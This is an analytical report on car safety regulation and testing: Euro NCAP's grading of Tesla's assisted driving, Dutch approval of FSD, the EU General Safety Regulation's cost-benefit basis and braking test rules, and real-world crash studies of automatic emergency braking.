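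A more serious criticism is that the grade was too lenient. The balance rule limits the score for assistance competence, but a strong safety backup score can make up for most of the loss. With 94 points for backup, the Tesla needed only 26 for competence to be "Moderate", the same grade as an MG that scored more than twice as much for competence. This is deliberate, as Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* puts unbalanced cars with good safety backup in the "Moderate" category. For a buyer, though, a car that is very good at avoiding crashes but poor at keeping its driver involved is different from one that is mediocre at both.

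The Model S result applies to Autopilot, not to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable assisted driving system, which also works in towns. According to VOI's *Euro NCAP on Tesla FSD*, Richard Schram, Euro NCAP's technical director, said in March 2026 that FSD was impressive but would probably not get a high rating because drivers might rely on it too much. Huanqiu's *欧洲安全机构直指特斯拉 FSD*, a Chinese account of the same interview, reports that Euro NCAP would focus on how strictly the system monitors the driver rather than how well it drives.

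For years, at least, Tesla took a different view of the name's importance. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla offered to rename FSD in Europe in October 2026. Tesla now sells the system there as Tesla Assisted Driving, a name that would qualify for Euro NCAP's 10 points.

### Whether a better grade means a more attentive driver

Euro NCAP grades the features that ought to keep drivers attentive, but its laboratories do not measure how attentive ordinary owners are after six months with the car. A direct check would record where the same drivers look, on the same roads, in cars with different grades. Fewer or shorter glances away from the road in cars graded "Very Good" would support the scheme. If drivers looked away just as much in those cars, Euro NCAP would have to give more weight to features that do keep drivers attentive,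 or accept that monitoring has little effect.

The largest set of figures on attention comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval. It covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. In 2.5 percent of them, the car had warned the driver about inattention in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla presents this as evidence of high attentiveness. It also reports 67 percent fewer signs of fatigue on motorways among drivers using FSD than among those driving Teslas manually with active safety features.

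Both results depend on Tesla's own monitoring system. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else may trigger no warning, and a less sensitive system would make drivers look more attentive. Even 2.5 percent amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes that occurred shortly after a warning.

Tesla reports that serious collisions were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But it acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when people switch the system on. It describes the results as associations, not proof of cause.

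ETSC takes the opposite position in a letter to transport ministers, citing independent research that found no evidence of safety benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Neither side's evidence compares systems with different grades, so even a decisive answer about FSD would not show whether the grades work. For now, the grades are best treated as an informed judgement about design. Marking down a system that stops steering when the driver passes out, for example, is easier to defend than rewarding a good handbook, because such a system is dangerous whatever the average owner does, while a handbook helps only if people read it.

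### Legal approval of the same systems

Assisted driving also needs type approval. UN Regulation 171 contains the requirements for "driver control assistance systems", the legal term for these products. Tesla's application asked for five exemptions, which give a good idea of what the regulation restricts:

- FSD would start manoeuvres itself on motorways without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided that a camera could monitor them.
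- It would do the same on other roads.
- It would not have to hold back a manoeuvre because the driver seemed distracted or had just received a warning.
- It could corner harder than the regulation allows.
- It could exceed the speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic.

Tesla also argued that its software conflicts with the regulation in a more basic way. FSD learns to drive from examples of human driving, while the regulation sets fixed rules for what a system may do. Euro NCAP's track tests avoid most of this problem because they measure whether the car brakes or stays in lane, regardless of how its software made the decision.

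Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows exemptions for new technology. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used it to approve FSD provisionally on 10 April 2026, initially for the Netherlands only. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. The car tracks their eyes, warns them if they stop paying attention and eventually locks them out of the system for a time. Other hands-off systems had already been approved. According to RDW, BMW has one for motorways that also changes lanes, and Ford obtained approval for BlueCruise through Article 39.

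RDW tested FSD for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. Tesla must now report on the system monthly instead of yearly. Outsiders cannot check all of this evidence, because RDW keeps commercially sensitive information confidential. RDW first called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June 2026 it softened this to "at least as safe".

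By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands, an average of 600 kilometres per car, without what RDW considers a relevant incident. This suggests that the system does not often fail in obvious ways, but fatal crashes are so rare that ordinary drivers could easily cover 24 million kilometres without one. It is also too early to tell how people supervise the system once they are used to it.

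A grade and an approval cover different parts of an assisted driving system. Euro NCAP's protocol is for motorways and roads between towns, and it gives only three points for slowing down at bends, roundabouts, junctions, traffic lights and stop signs. It does not assess how a car turns across city traffic or gives way at a crossing. RDW's tests did include busy urban traffic, but buyers cannot tell from an approval whether a system met the requirements comfortably or only just.

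Euro NCAP awards points only if the function lets a driver set the cruise control no more than 10 km/h above the speed limit. FSD could originally exceed the limit by up to 50 percent, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a reduction to 10 percent in November 2026 at Tesla's request. The new margin is stricter than Euro NCAP's where the limit is below 100 km/h and looser where it is higher.

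Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for the EU. Belgium and Denmark did so in June, although a Danish motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026). Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands, including Italy, the largest of them. EU-wide approval needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

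The responsible committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes. The vote also matters to other manufacturers, because if the EU authorises the exemptions, the Commission must work to align Regulation 171 with them.

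## From consumer test to EU law

EU regulation of emergency braking is further along than that of assisted driving. Since July 2026 the EU has required every new car to brake automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP had already been scoring cars on all three kinds of braking for years. The Commission's documents support the view that these ratings made the law easier to adopt but did not prompt it.

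### How the review began

The General Safety Regulation of 2019 replaced a 2009 regulation of the same name, which the EU had adopted together with a separate one on pedestrian protection. Both 2009 regulations required the European Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council on new safety technology, so the Commission would have had to review the rules regardless of what Euro NCAP did.

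The European Commission hired TRL, the British laboratory where the idea for Euro NCAP originated. TRL's first study, published in March 2015, gave rough costs and benefits for 55 possible measures, according to the Commission's *Revision of the EU General Safety Regulation and Pedestrian Safety Regulation* (2018), a set of slides for a debate in the European Parliament. The slides list Euro NCAP among the organisations consulted, alongside carmakers, suppliers, insurers, governments and victims' groups.

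The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the proposal for the new law, describes the next steps. The Commission drew up the first list of measures, and outside organisations added to it. At a meeting in October 2014, participants discussed the measures in three colour-coded groups: green for those likely to be feasible and worth their cost, orange for doubtful ones and red for unlikely ones. By February 2016, the Commission had a shortlist of 19 measures.

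TRL then studied the shortlist in more depth and presented its figures to 72 people from 54 organisations. Carmakers and their suppliers checked each other's cost estimates. This was sensible because carmakers have a reason to overstate the cost of a new requirement, while suppliers hoping to sell the equipment have a reason to understate it. Where only one side knew the costs, as with redesigned lorry cabs, the Commission had to accept a much wider range.

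Euro NCAP is not on the list of organisations that gave input at this second stage, but one of its members, the UK Department for Transport, is. Some of the people who ran consumer tests evidently also advised on law. Such influence is real but hard to trace, because an official may draw on experience from a Euro NCAP working group without citing it.

The Commission dropped, for example, a crash test in which only a narrow strip of the car's front hits an obstacle. The test looked worthwhile by itself, but lane keeping systems would prevent many of the same crashes, according to data supplied on behalf of the industry, and the remaining benefit no longer justified strengthening the car's structure.

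### Counting what a law would add

TRL first identified the crashes that each system could affect. For braking behind another vehicle, these were front-to-rear crashes between two motor vehicles, excluding motorcycles. TRL took the share of such crashes from British police records and scaled it to the EU. It then assumed that cars with the system would have 19 percent fewer deaths in these crashes, and less severe injuries in another 19 percent. For pedestrians hit by the front of a car, both figures were 24.4 percent.

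Several systems can prevent the same crash, so TRL applied them one after another. Suppose 100 people would die in crashes that both speed assistance and emergency braking could prevent, and each system alone would save 19 of them. Speed assistance acts first and leaves 81 deaths. Braking then prevents 19 percent of those 81, or about 15, so together the two systems save 34 people rather than 38.

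Finally, TRL had to estimate how many cars would get each system without a law. The European Commission wrote that manufacturers fit safety technology voluntarily partly to get good Euro NCAP ratings, and it counted that effect in the baseline, the forecast with no new EU action. For systems with little evidence, a panel of TRL experts judged how much pressure the industry would face, including whether Euro NCAP was likely to reward the system.

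The table gives TRL's assumptions for new cars. The last column is the share of new cars that would eventually have the system without a law.

| System | First on sale | Voluntary fitment levels off | Final share without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles | 2009 | 2023 | 80% |
| Braking for pedestrians | 2012 | 2026 | 80% |
| Braking for cyclists | 2015 | 2029 | 80% |
| Drowsiness warning | 2011 | 2025 | 40% |
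| Emergency lane keeping | 2018 | 2032 | 40% |
| Speed assistance | 2015 | Not applicable | None |
| Distraction warning | 2018 | Not applicable | None |

These percentages are coarse because TRL allowed only none, 40 percent or 80 percent. They matter a good deal, since the calculation counts only the cars that would not have the system without the law. If manufacturers sell ten million cars a year and would equip 80 percent anyway, a law adds the system to two million. If they would equip only 40 percent, it adds the system to six million, and both the costs and the lives saved are three times as high. For this reason, TRL also ran the calculation with voluntary fitment at half the assumed level.

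The more widely Euro NCAP spreads a system, the less a law requiring it appears to achieve. If an assessment finds only a small benefit from a legal requirement, the system may work poorly, or most cars may have been expected to have it already.

The Commission compared three packages. For passenger cars, the first included emergency lane keeping and braking for vehicles. The second added braking for pedestrians and cyclists, speed assistance and drowsiness warnings, among other things. The third added distraction warnings and reversing cameras or sensors.

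| Package for cars | Initial cost per car | Deaths prevented, 2021–2037 | Total benefit | Total cost | Benefit per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €201 | 13,785 | €37.5 bn | €12.7 bn | €2.95 |
| Second | €360 | 20,081 | €57.4 bn | €26.9 bn | €2.14 |
| Third | €516 | 21,337 | €64.1 bn | €46.0 bn | €1.39 |

The Commission chose the third package, whose total benefits exceed its costs. However, moving from the second package to the third adds €19.1 billion in costs and only €6.7 billion in benefits, or about 35 cents for each extra euro spent. The Commission conceded that the additional lives saved were not proportionate to the additional cost, but pointed to a 17 percent increase in the number of serious injuries prevented and argued that the cost was small compared with the price of a car.

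None of this counts against emergency braking, which was in the first two packages. Going from the first package to the second brought €19.9 billion in benefits at a cost of €14.2 billion. But the comparison does show why anyone assessing a bundle of requirements should calculate what each addition contributes, since a bundle can do well on average even if one item in it does poorly.

### What became compulsory, and when

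The EU adopted the regulation in November 2019. Each requirement takes effect in two stages. On the first date, authorities stop approving new types of car that lack the system. On the second, usually two years later, they stop registering any new car without it, including models designed before the rule. The dates below come from the August 2026 consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019).

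| Requirement | New types | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for obstacles and moving vehicles | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Emergency lane keeping | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Intelligent speed assistance | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Drowsiness and attention warning | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Advanced distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

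Carmakers had two more years to add lane keeping to cars with hydraulic power steering, provided those cars had a lane departure warning in the meantime. An electric motor can turn the steering wheel slightly on command, which is harder to do with a purely hydraulic system.

Driver monitoring appears twice because the law covers two systems. A drowsiness warning can work from signals the car already has, such as erratic steering, and TRL put its cost at €9 per car. A distraction warning must detect within moments that the driver has stopped attending to the road. TRL assumed that this would need a sensor facing the driver, such as a camera, costing €110 per car. Because the law requires something similar, many cars will have the hardware for Euro NCAP's driver monitoring tests.

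The regulation also requires the warning systems to delete data immediately after processing it and forbids sharing it with third parties. This protects drivers, but it also prevents researchers from using these systems to find out whether people supervise assisted driving properly.

The regulation sets few performance limits itself. It leaves most of them to separate technical rules, which the Commission had to publish at least 15 months before the first date. For several systems it missed that deadline:

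| System | Technical rule published | Time before the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | 16 August 2021 | Under 11 months |
| Speed assistance | 17 November 2021 | Under 8 months |
| Distraction warning | 22 November 2023 | Under 8 months |

In August 2022 the European Commission's *General Safety Regulation* (2022), a list of the technical rules then in place, still had the entry "No requirements yet" for distraction warnings. Manufacturers had known since 2019 that the systems would be compulsory, and they could follow the drafts, but Euro NCAP gave them two years' notice of the exact points and thresholds for 2026. A law can take a decade to arrive and still leave engineers only months with the final text, which the usual contrast between slow law and fast consumer tests overlooks.

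### The legal braking test

The regulation requires cars to detect vehicles and obstacles in the first phase and pedestrians and cyclists in the second, but it contains no test speeds. UN Regulation 152, which governments negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets those speeds. A car approved under the UN regulation counts as approved in the EU.

Some of the basic conditions resemble Euro NCAP's. Under the European Union rules, braking must be active whenever the driver starts the car. Switching it off must take a sequence of actions, and the driver must be able to override it. The tests themselves differ much more:

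| | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Stationary car, slower car ahead, crossing pedestrian, crossing cyclist | 21, including junctions, oncoming cars, motorcycles and a child hidden by parked cars |
| Speed of the tested car | 10–60 km/h towards cars, 20–60 km/h towards pedestrians and cyclists | 10–80 km/h towards a stationary car; a warning can be enough from 60 km/h |
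| Light | Daylight | Daylight, plus darkness for most pedestrian tests |
| Load | Lightly loaded and fully loaded | 200 kg, including driver and equipment |
| Targets | Ordinary car or soft target; soft pedestrian and cyclist | Soft targets from an approved list |
| Required result | Stationary car: no impact up to about 40 km/h, and an impact at no more than 35 km/h when driving at 60 km/h | No legal minimum; better performance earns more points |
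| False reactions | Manufacturer shows that the system does not brake needlessly in set traffic situations | Manufacturer supplies evidence if the car brakes hard in certain tests; Euro NCAP may run its own |
| Number of runs | Two for each test, with a third if one fails | Manufacturer predicts every grid cell; the laboratory checks a random selection in most scenarios |
| Who tests | Technical service designated by an authority | Laboratory accredited by Euro NCAP |

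For a stationary car, the legal limits at both 40 and 60 km/h require the approaching car to brake hard from about 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit. This assumes that it decelerates at 9 m/s² and that its brakes reach full force instantly. Stopping from 40 km/h then takes 6.9 metres, which the car would cover in 0.62 seconds at its original speed. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h takes 10.2 metres, which it would cover in 0.61 seconds at its original speed.

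To avoid hitting the stationary car at 60 km/h, the same car would have to start braking 0.93 seconds before impact, a third of a second earlier than a car that only meets the legal minimum. There is a case for allowing the later braking in a law that applies to every car, because earlier braking would interrupt more drivers who have seen the obstacle and are about to steer around it.

An impact at 35 km/h is still serious, although the car has lost about two thirds of its kinetic energy. Euro NCAP's original proportional scoring would have given such a run 42 percent of the points. EU law simply counts it as a pass, and a buyer cannot tell this car from one that stopped metres short of the target.

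The legal test is more demanding in at least one respect, because the UN regulation also covers a fully loaded car. A family car with five people and luggage has more mass to stop, and its weight is distributed differently between the axles. Euro NCAP's standard programme does not show how a car performs under that load.

### Whether ratings led to the law

The order of events fits the claim fairly well. Automatic braking for cars and pedestrians first became mandatory on new vehicle types eight years after Euro NCAP began testing it, and braking for cyclists six years after. Some manufacturers already sold all three kinds by the time of the impact assessment, so the Commission could treat them as existing products with known prices.

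The Commission based its schedule partly on how common each system already was. Its first package drew on systems found on 5 to 90 percent of new vehicles. Systems that were less common or needed more development went into later packages or got later dates. A consumer test that had persuaded manufacturers to fit emergency braking would therefore have favored earlier regulation of it, even if the Commission had never considered the test's ratings.

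Existing test equipment probably helped too. Laboratories already had soft targets representing cars, pedestrians and cyclists from the consumer tests. Without them, negotiators would have had to develop the equipment as well as agree on the limits.

But the EU had accepted the principle of automatic braking before Euro NCAP tested it. The 2009 regulation provided for it on lorries and buses, and it became compulsory on new ones from November 2015, according to the European Commission. Euro NCAP's working group on braking tests began only in 2011, so legislators did not need a consumer programme to suggest extending the requirement from heavy vehicles to cars.

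The lorry rules are a better precedent for braking for vehicles than for braking for people, because they did not require pedestrian or cyclist detection. The European Commission still listed that detection in 2018 as something to add. Euro NCAP's influence on the law is most plausible for pedestrian braking, which it tested well before any EU requirement.

The role of other countries is harder to interpret. By 2018, Japan, Russia, Canada and others had begun work on UN standards for braking and lane keeping, which suggests that the UN would have taken up the subject without Euro NCAP. But the Commission attributed their interest partly to its own open consultations and regular reports to UN working groups. The countries' involvement shows that the law had several origins, and Euro NCAP may have been one of them.

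Similar scenarios are weak evidence for or against the UN regulation having borrowed from Euro NCAP. Both test a stationary car, a slower car and a crossing pedestrian, but anyone who ranks European crashes would arrive at much the same list. The Commission had 96 types of crash reviewed for how often they happen and whether technology could address them. Copied scoring or impact points would be better evidence of borrowing, but the UN regulation has its own pass limits instead.

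Speed assistance fits the claim least well. Euro NCAP had rewarded speed limiters since 2009, but TRL still expected no voluntary uptake of intelligent speed assistance, and the EU made it compulsory on the same dates as emergency braking that detects other vehicles. TRL also expected no voluntary uptake of distraction warnings, and they became law too. A system evidently did not need to be widely fitted before the EU required it.

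The impact assessment's main argument was that voluntary fitment was too slow, so on this account the law exists partly because ratings alone had not been enough. The Commission wrote that mainly larger luxury cars had benefited from the new technology, and that manufacturers rarely went beyond the law in protecting pedestrians. It also rejected a voluntary agreement with the industry that might have taken its performance requirements from programmes such as Euro NCAP. Many manufacturers would have had to join, and the agreement might still not have covered every category of vehicle. Neither the Parliament nor the member states supported the idea, and an earlier voluntary agreement, on softer bonnets and bumpers, had failed in 2001.

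The evidence best supports the conclusion that ratings made legislating easier and less risky, and probably brought forward the requirement to detect pedestrians and cyclists. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that the EU would not have acted without them. Properly testing that claim would require a comparable region with the same sensor prices and crash problems but no consumer ratings, and every plausible candidate shares its manufacturers with Europe.

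### What the law does to the ratings

Once the law requires every new car to brake automatically for a stationary car, a consumer programme gains little by giving points for having the system, though it can still give points for how well the system works. The obvious next step is to drop the basic scenarios and use the track time for harder ones.

Euro NCAP has so far added more scenarios than it has dropped. Its 2026 protocol still includes the stationary car at 10 to 60 km/h, the range that UN Regulation 152 covers, but it also includes scenarios with motorcycles, at junctions and in darkness, which the legal test lacks.

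If Euro NCAP dropped the basic stationary-car test too early, the legal limit would become the only check, and a manufacturer could let performance at 60 km/h slip from a full stop to a 35 km/h impact without losing a star. Dropping the test is safe only if a harder one would expose the same weakness. A test with the stationary car partly outside the tested car's path might do that, but a junction test probably would not, because the tested car has to recognise a different side of the target and predict its movement.

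A programme can save laboratory time by checking easy scenarios at random. It keeps these scenarios in the published grid, so manufacturers still have to pass them, but runs each one on only a few cars.

The law also covers the cheapest cars, on which star ratings have the least effect, and it applies to vans from the same dates. Euro NCAP can therefore set its thresholds for the better cars, with less concern for the worst ones.

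### Changes in 2025 and the review due in 2027

The latest amendment listed in the consolidated text of August 2026 is Delegated Regulation 2025/1122, which the Commission adopted on 5 June 2025 and published in August 2025. It updates technical references without changing the dates for the systems in the table above. For emergency braking, it refers to a newer version of UN Regulation 152. It also brings assisted driving under UN Regulation 171 and adds rules for automated valet parking, in both cases only for cars that have the system.

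The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an earlier amendment. When the Commission writes technical rules for automated vehicles that use an AI system as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission decides how to build those requirements into vehicle rules, and they do not apply to the car directly.

A larger revision could follow from the first formal evaluation, which the Commission must submit by 7 July 2027 and repeat every five years. The European Union regulation requires it to report how widely the safety systems have spread, whether they work as intended and how convenient they are for drivers. It must also examine the error rate of speed assistance on real roads, and it can propose new legislation if the results show a need for it. Euro NCAP's road drives already measure some of this, so lawmakers could use consumer test results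 as evidence of performance in the next round of legislation, whereas in 2018 such results served mainly to predict how many cars would have a system.

The Commission will also have data it lacked in 2018, from the event data recorders that new cars must now carry. These store a car's speed, its braking and the state of its safety systems just before, during and after a collision. National authorities may use the anonymous records for crash research. In 2018 the Commission could not work out how much of the fall in road deaths was due to vehicle safety law, partly because it had too little detailed crash data from across the EU.

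## How test results compare with performance on the road

Researchers now have enough crash data to compare cars with and without autonomous emergency braking (AEB). The largest study found that AEB roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. Estimates of the reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists range from 8 to 27 percent, which is low given that AEB regularly stops cars in front of a dummy on a test track.

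Much of this evidence comes from the US. Euro NCAP does not rate cars for the US market, and US consumer tests use their own speeds, lighting and scoring. The US figures therefore show how well AEB works in traffic, but not how well a good Euro NCAP score predicts that performance.

### Counting crashes that did not happen

Police reports do not record the crashes that AEB prevents, so researchers estimate its effect by comparing the crashes of cars with and without it. A car driven twice as far has about twice as many chances to crash, but researchers seldom know how far each car was driven. They therefore also count crashes that AEB should not affect, usually those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. These happen more often the more time a car spends in traffic, whether or not it has AEB. Researchers call this method induced exposure.

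Suppose cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 60 times and were hit from behind 300 times, while for cars without AEB the figures were 100 and 300.

- With AEB, the ratio is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20.
- Without AEB, it is 100 ÷ 300 = 0.33.
- Dividing 0.20 by 0.33 gives 0.60, so AEB is associated with a 40 percent reduction.

The number of cars in each group does not affect the result. With half as many AEB cars, the counts would be about 30 and 150, and the result would be the same.

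The method fails if AEB changes how often the car is hit from behind, which is possible because hard automatic braking can surprise the driver behind. If AEB had no effect on pedestrian crashes but made these rear impacts 10 percent more common, cars with AEB would have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 330 rear impacts, compared with 100 for every 300 in cars without it. The calculation would show a false 9 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, about as large as some published effects.

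Data from the United States suggest that AEB does not cause many rear impacts. Carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pool these data in a partnership called PARTS. NHTSA's *PARTS* found a 50 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes using each vehicle's actual mileage, and a 48 percent reduction using the crash-based method. If AEB caused many rear impacts, the crash-based figure should have been clearly higher than the mileage-based one.

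Other differences between the two groups of cars can also distort the result:

- Newer cars have other safety equipment. UDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by the German insurers' accident research arm, looked at crashes with oncoming traffic. In that sample, 66 percent of the cars with AEB also had lane-keeping systems, compared with 2 percent of the cars without AEB.
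- Drivers who pay extra for AEB may be more careful than those who don't.
- A car used mainly on motorways meets few pedestrians but plenty of traffic that can hit it from behind. If such cars are more likely to have AEB, the system will seem to protect pedestrians better than it does.
- Records usually show whether the factory fitted the system, not whether the driver had switched it off. This makes a system look less effective than it is when it is on.

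Researchers adjust for some of this statistically. The car's age is especially hard to adjust for, because most recent cars have AEB and few without it are available for comparison. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) therefore measures how much cars without AEB improved from one model year to the next between 2015 and 2019. It then subtracts the same yearly improvement from the results for newer cars, which assumes that the trend continued at the same pace.

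### Running into the vehicle ahead

Fildes and colleagues reported the first convincing result in *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (2015). They pooled crash data from Australia and five European countries and found 38 percent fewer rear-end crashes among cars with AEB. According to Work Truck's *Study Underscores Merits of Automatic Braking Tech* (2015), the data covered two-vehicle injury crashes, and Euro NCAP and ANCAP took part in the analysis.

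These early systems typically worked only up to 30 or 50 km/h, as ETSC's *New study confirms real-world safety benefits of autonomous emergency braking* (2015) explains. But Fildes and colleagues found no statistical difference in their effect between roads with limits up to 60 km/h and faster ones. This may be because many rear-end crashes on fast roads happen in slow queues, or because the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

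PARTS has since used far more data, matching nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes in which they were the striking vehicle. With so many crashes, the margin of error is only about half a percentage point.

The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. This figure is plausibly higher because AEB prevents some crashes and makes others too mild to fall in that category. The reduction was only 42 percent for serious and fatal crashes. PARTS suggests that many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle.

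AEB has also improved, but slowly for six years of development. It reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5 percent in vehicles from model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6 percent in those from 2021–2023, so nearly half of these crashes still happen.

The German evidence covers fewer but more serious crashes. UDV examined about 3,000 insurance cases from 2011 to 2022, each with an injury and at least €15,000 in damage, and compared the types of crashes involving cars with and without AEB. Collisions with a moving or waiting vehicle ahead made up a quarter of crashes for cars without AEB and 12.5 percent for cars with it. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, 68 percent of the cars with AEB had braked before impact, compared with 42 percent of those without it.

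### Hitting pedestrians and cyclists

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published the first broad study of pedestrian AEB in 2022. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without the system in models where it was optional, using induced exposure and, as a second method, crashes per insured year. Comparing cars of the same model removes many differences in design, but more careful drivers may have been more likely to choose the option.

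Two studies come from Sweden, and both have a co-author at the insurer Folksam. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, 2023) reported first results, which USDOT summarises in *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024). *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) followed with a larger analysis. *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking* (Keall and Newstead, 2026) covers injury crashes in Australia and New Zealand from 2016 to 2023.

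| Study | Fewer crashes with | Effect in darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, 2022 (US) | Pedestrians: 27% | None on unlit roads |
| Kullgren and colleagues, 2023 (Sweden) | Pedestrians: 8%; cyclists: 21% | None |
| Amin and colleagues, 2025 (Sweden) | Pedestrians: 20%; cyclists: 20% | 17% and 20%, but neither is statistically significant |
| PARTS, 2025 (US) | Pedestrians, cyclists and others on the road without a motor vehicle: 8.5% | No detectable difference |
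| Keall and Newstead, 2026 (Australia, New Zealand) | Pedestrians and cyclists: 17% | Greater than by day |

In the Swedish data, cars with pedestrian AEB hit 438 pedestrians and were hit from behind by other vehicles 1,361 times. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were hit from behind 4,206 times. The ratio of pedestrian crashes to rear-end crashes was therefore 0.32 with AEB and 0.40 without it, a 20 percent reduction. Because the group with AEB had only a few hundred pedestrian crashes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent.

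Much of the disagreement between the studies could be chance, since the PARTS range of 4 to 13 percent overlaps the Australasian range of 5 to 27 percent. The studies' definitions also differ. PARTS counts cyclists and people on scooters together with pedestrians, and a system built to recognise people on foot may do little for cyclists and scooter riders.

Keall and Newstead provide the best evidence that the benefit is real. They found no reduction in pedestrian and cyclist crashes for cars whose AEB could not detect pedestrians. Those cars should share many of the advantages of newer cars with careful owners, so if those advantages explained the 17 percent reduction, crashes should have fallen somewhat for these cars too. The comparison is less favourable for motorcyclists. Crashes with them fell by 11 percent in cars with pedestrian detection and by 8 percent in cars with other AEB, and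 only the first figure was statistically significant.

Amin and colleagues cite a simulation study that predicted 84 to 87 percent fewer pedestrian deaths, a much larger reduction than the 20 percent for crashes. Deaths can fall more than crashes because a system can save lives by slowing the car even if it still hits someone. To check whether AEB had made the remaining crashes less severe, the Swedish researchers compared injuries. About 12 percent of the pedestrians in hospital records had a serious injury, whether or not the car had AEB. The researchers suggest that AEB may have prevented a fifth of the crashes completely and had no effect on the other four fifths.

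This interpretation goes further than the data allow. Only 138 of the injured pedestrians in the hospital records had been hit by a car with AEB, so the study could have missed a one-third drop in serious injuries. The share of serious injuries can also stay the same while their number falls, if AEB turns some serious crashes into mild ones and prevents some mild ones altogether. For this reason, PARTS compares the number of crashes at each level of severity with the same set of rear impacts, instead of comparing injury shares.

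### Snow, bends and high speeds

Standard track tests take place on a dry surface in good visibility. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives the share of cars with AEB among those that struck another vehicle and among those that were struck. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much AEB reduces striking crashes in each condition. On dry roads, for example, 20.6 percent of the striking cars had AEB, or 0.26 cars with AEB for every car without it. Among the struck cars, the share was 38.2 percent, or 0.62 cars with AEB for every car without it. Dividing 0.26 by 0.62 gives 0.42, an estimated reduction of 58 percent.

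| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Rough reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Daylight | 20.5% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Darkness without street lamps | 21.0% | 34.1% | 49% |

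All of these reductions are too high, because the calculation ignores the age of the cars and everything else that PARTS adjusts for. The differences between the rows are more informative. AEB seems to lose little of its effect on wet roads but more than half on snow and ice, where the tyres cannot deliver the braking the system commands and slush may also cover the sensors. In a curve, the vehicle ahead is not straight in front of the car, so the system has to determine which lane that vehicle is in.

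PARTS warns that such patterns are associations and may have other causes, such as different driving habits. But its 2025 study, which adjusted for other factors, also found that AEB was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and on roads that were not dry.

In the Swedish results, however, pedestrian AEB was associated with 34 percent fewer crashes in rain, fog and snow, compared with 17 percent fewer in good visibility, although the margins of error overlap. Nobody has a good account of why a camera would work better in fog, so chance is the most likely explanation.

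Findings on the effect of speed are also mixed. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that, in Cicchino's study, pedestrian AEB was associated with a 32 percent reduction on roads with limits up to 25 mph (40 km/h), but none at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. UDV also found AEB less effective at high speeds and on motorways. In Sweden, by contrast, cyclist AEB had a larger effect on roads with limits of 60 km/h and above (43 percent) than on slower roads (18 percent). Only 19 of the crashes on the faster roads involved a car with the system, so the US and German results deserve more weight.

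### Darkness and reflective clothing

In Cicchino's study of US data, according to CHOP, pedestrian AEB reduced crashes by 32 percent in daylight and by 33 percent at night, dawn or dusk where there was artificial light. The effect disappeared only on unlit roads. Euro NCAP's night tests use street lamps whenever the pedestrian crosses, so the standard tests don't cover a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in front of dipped headlights.

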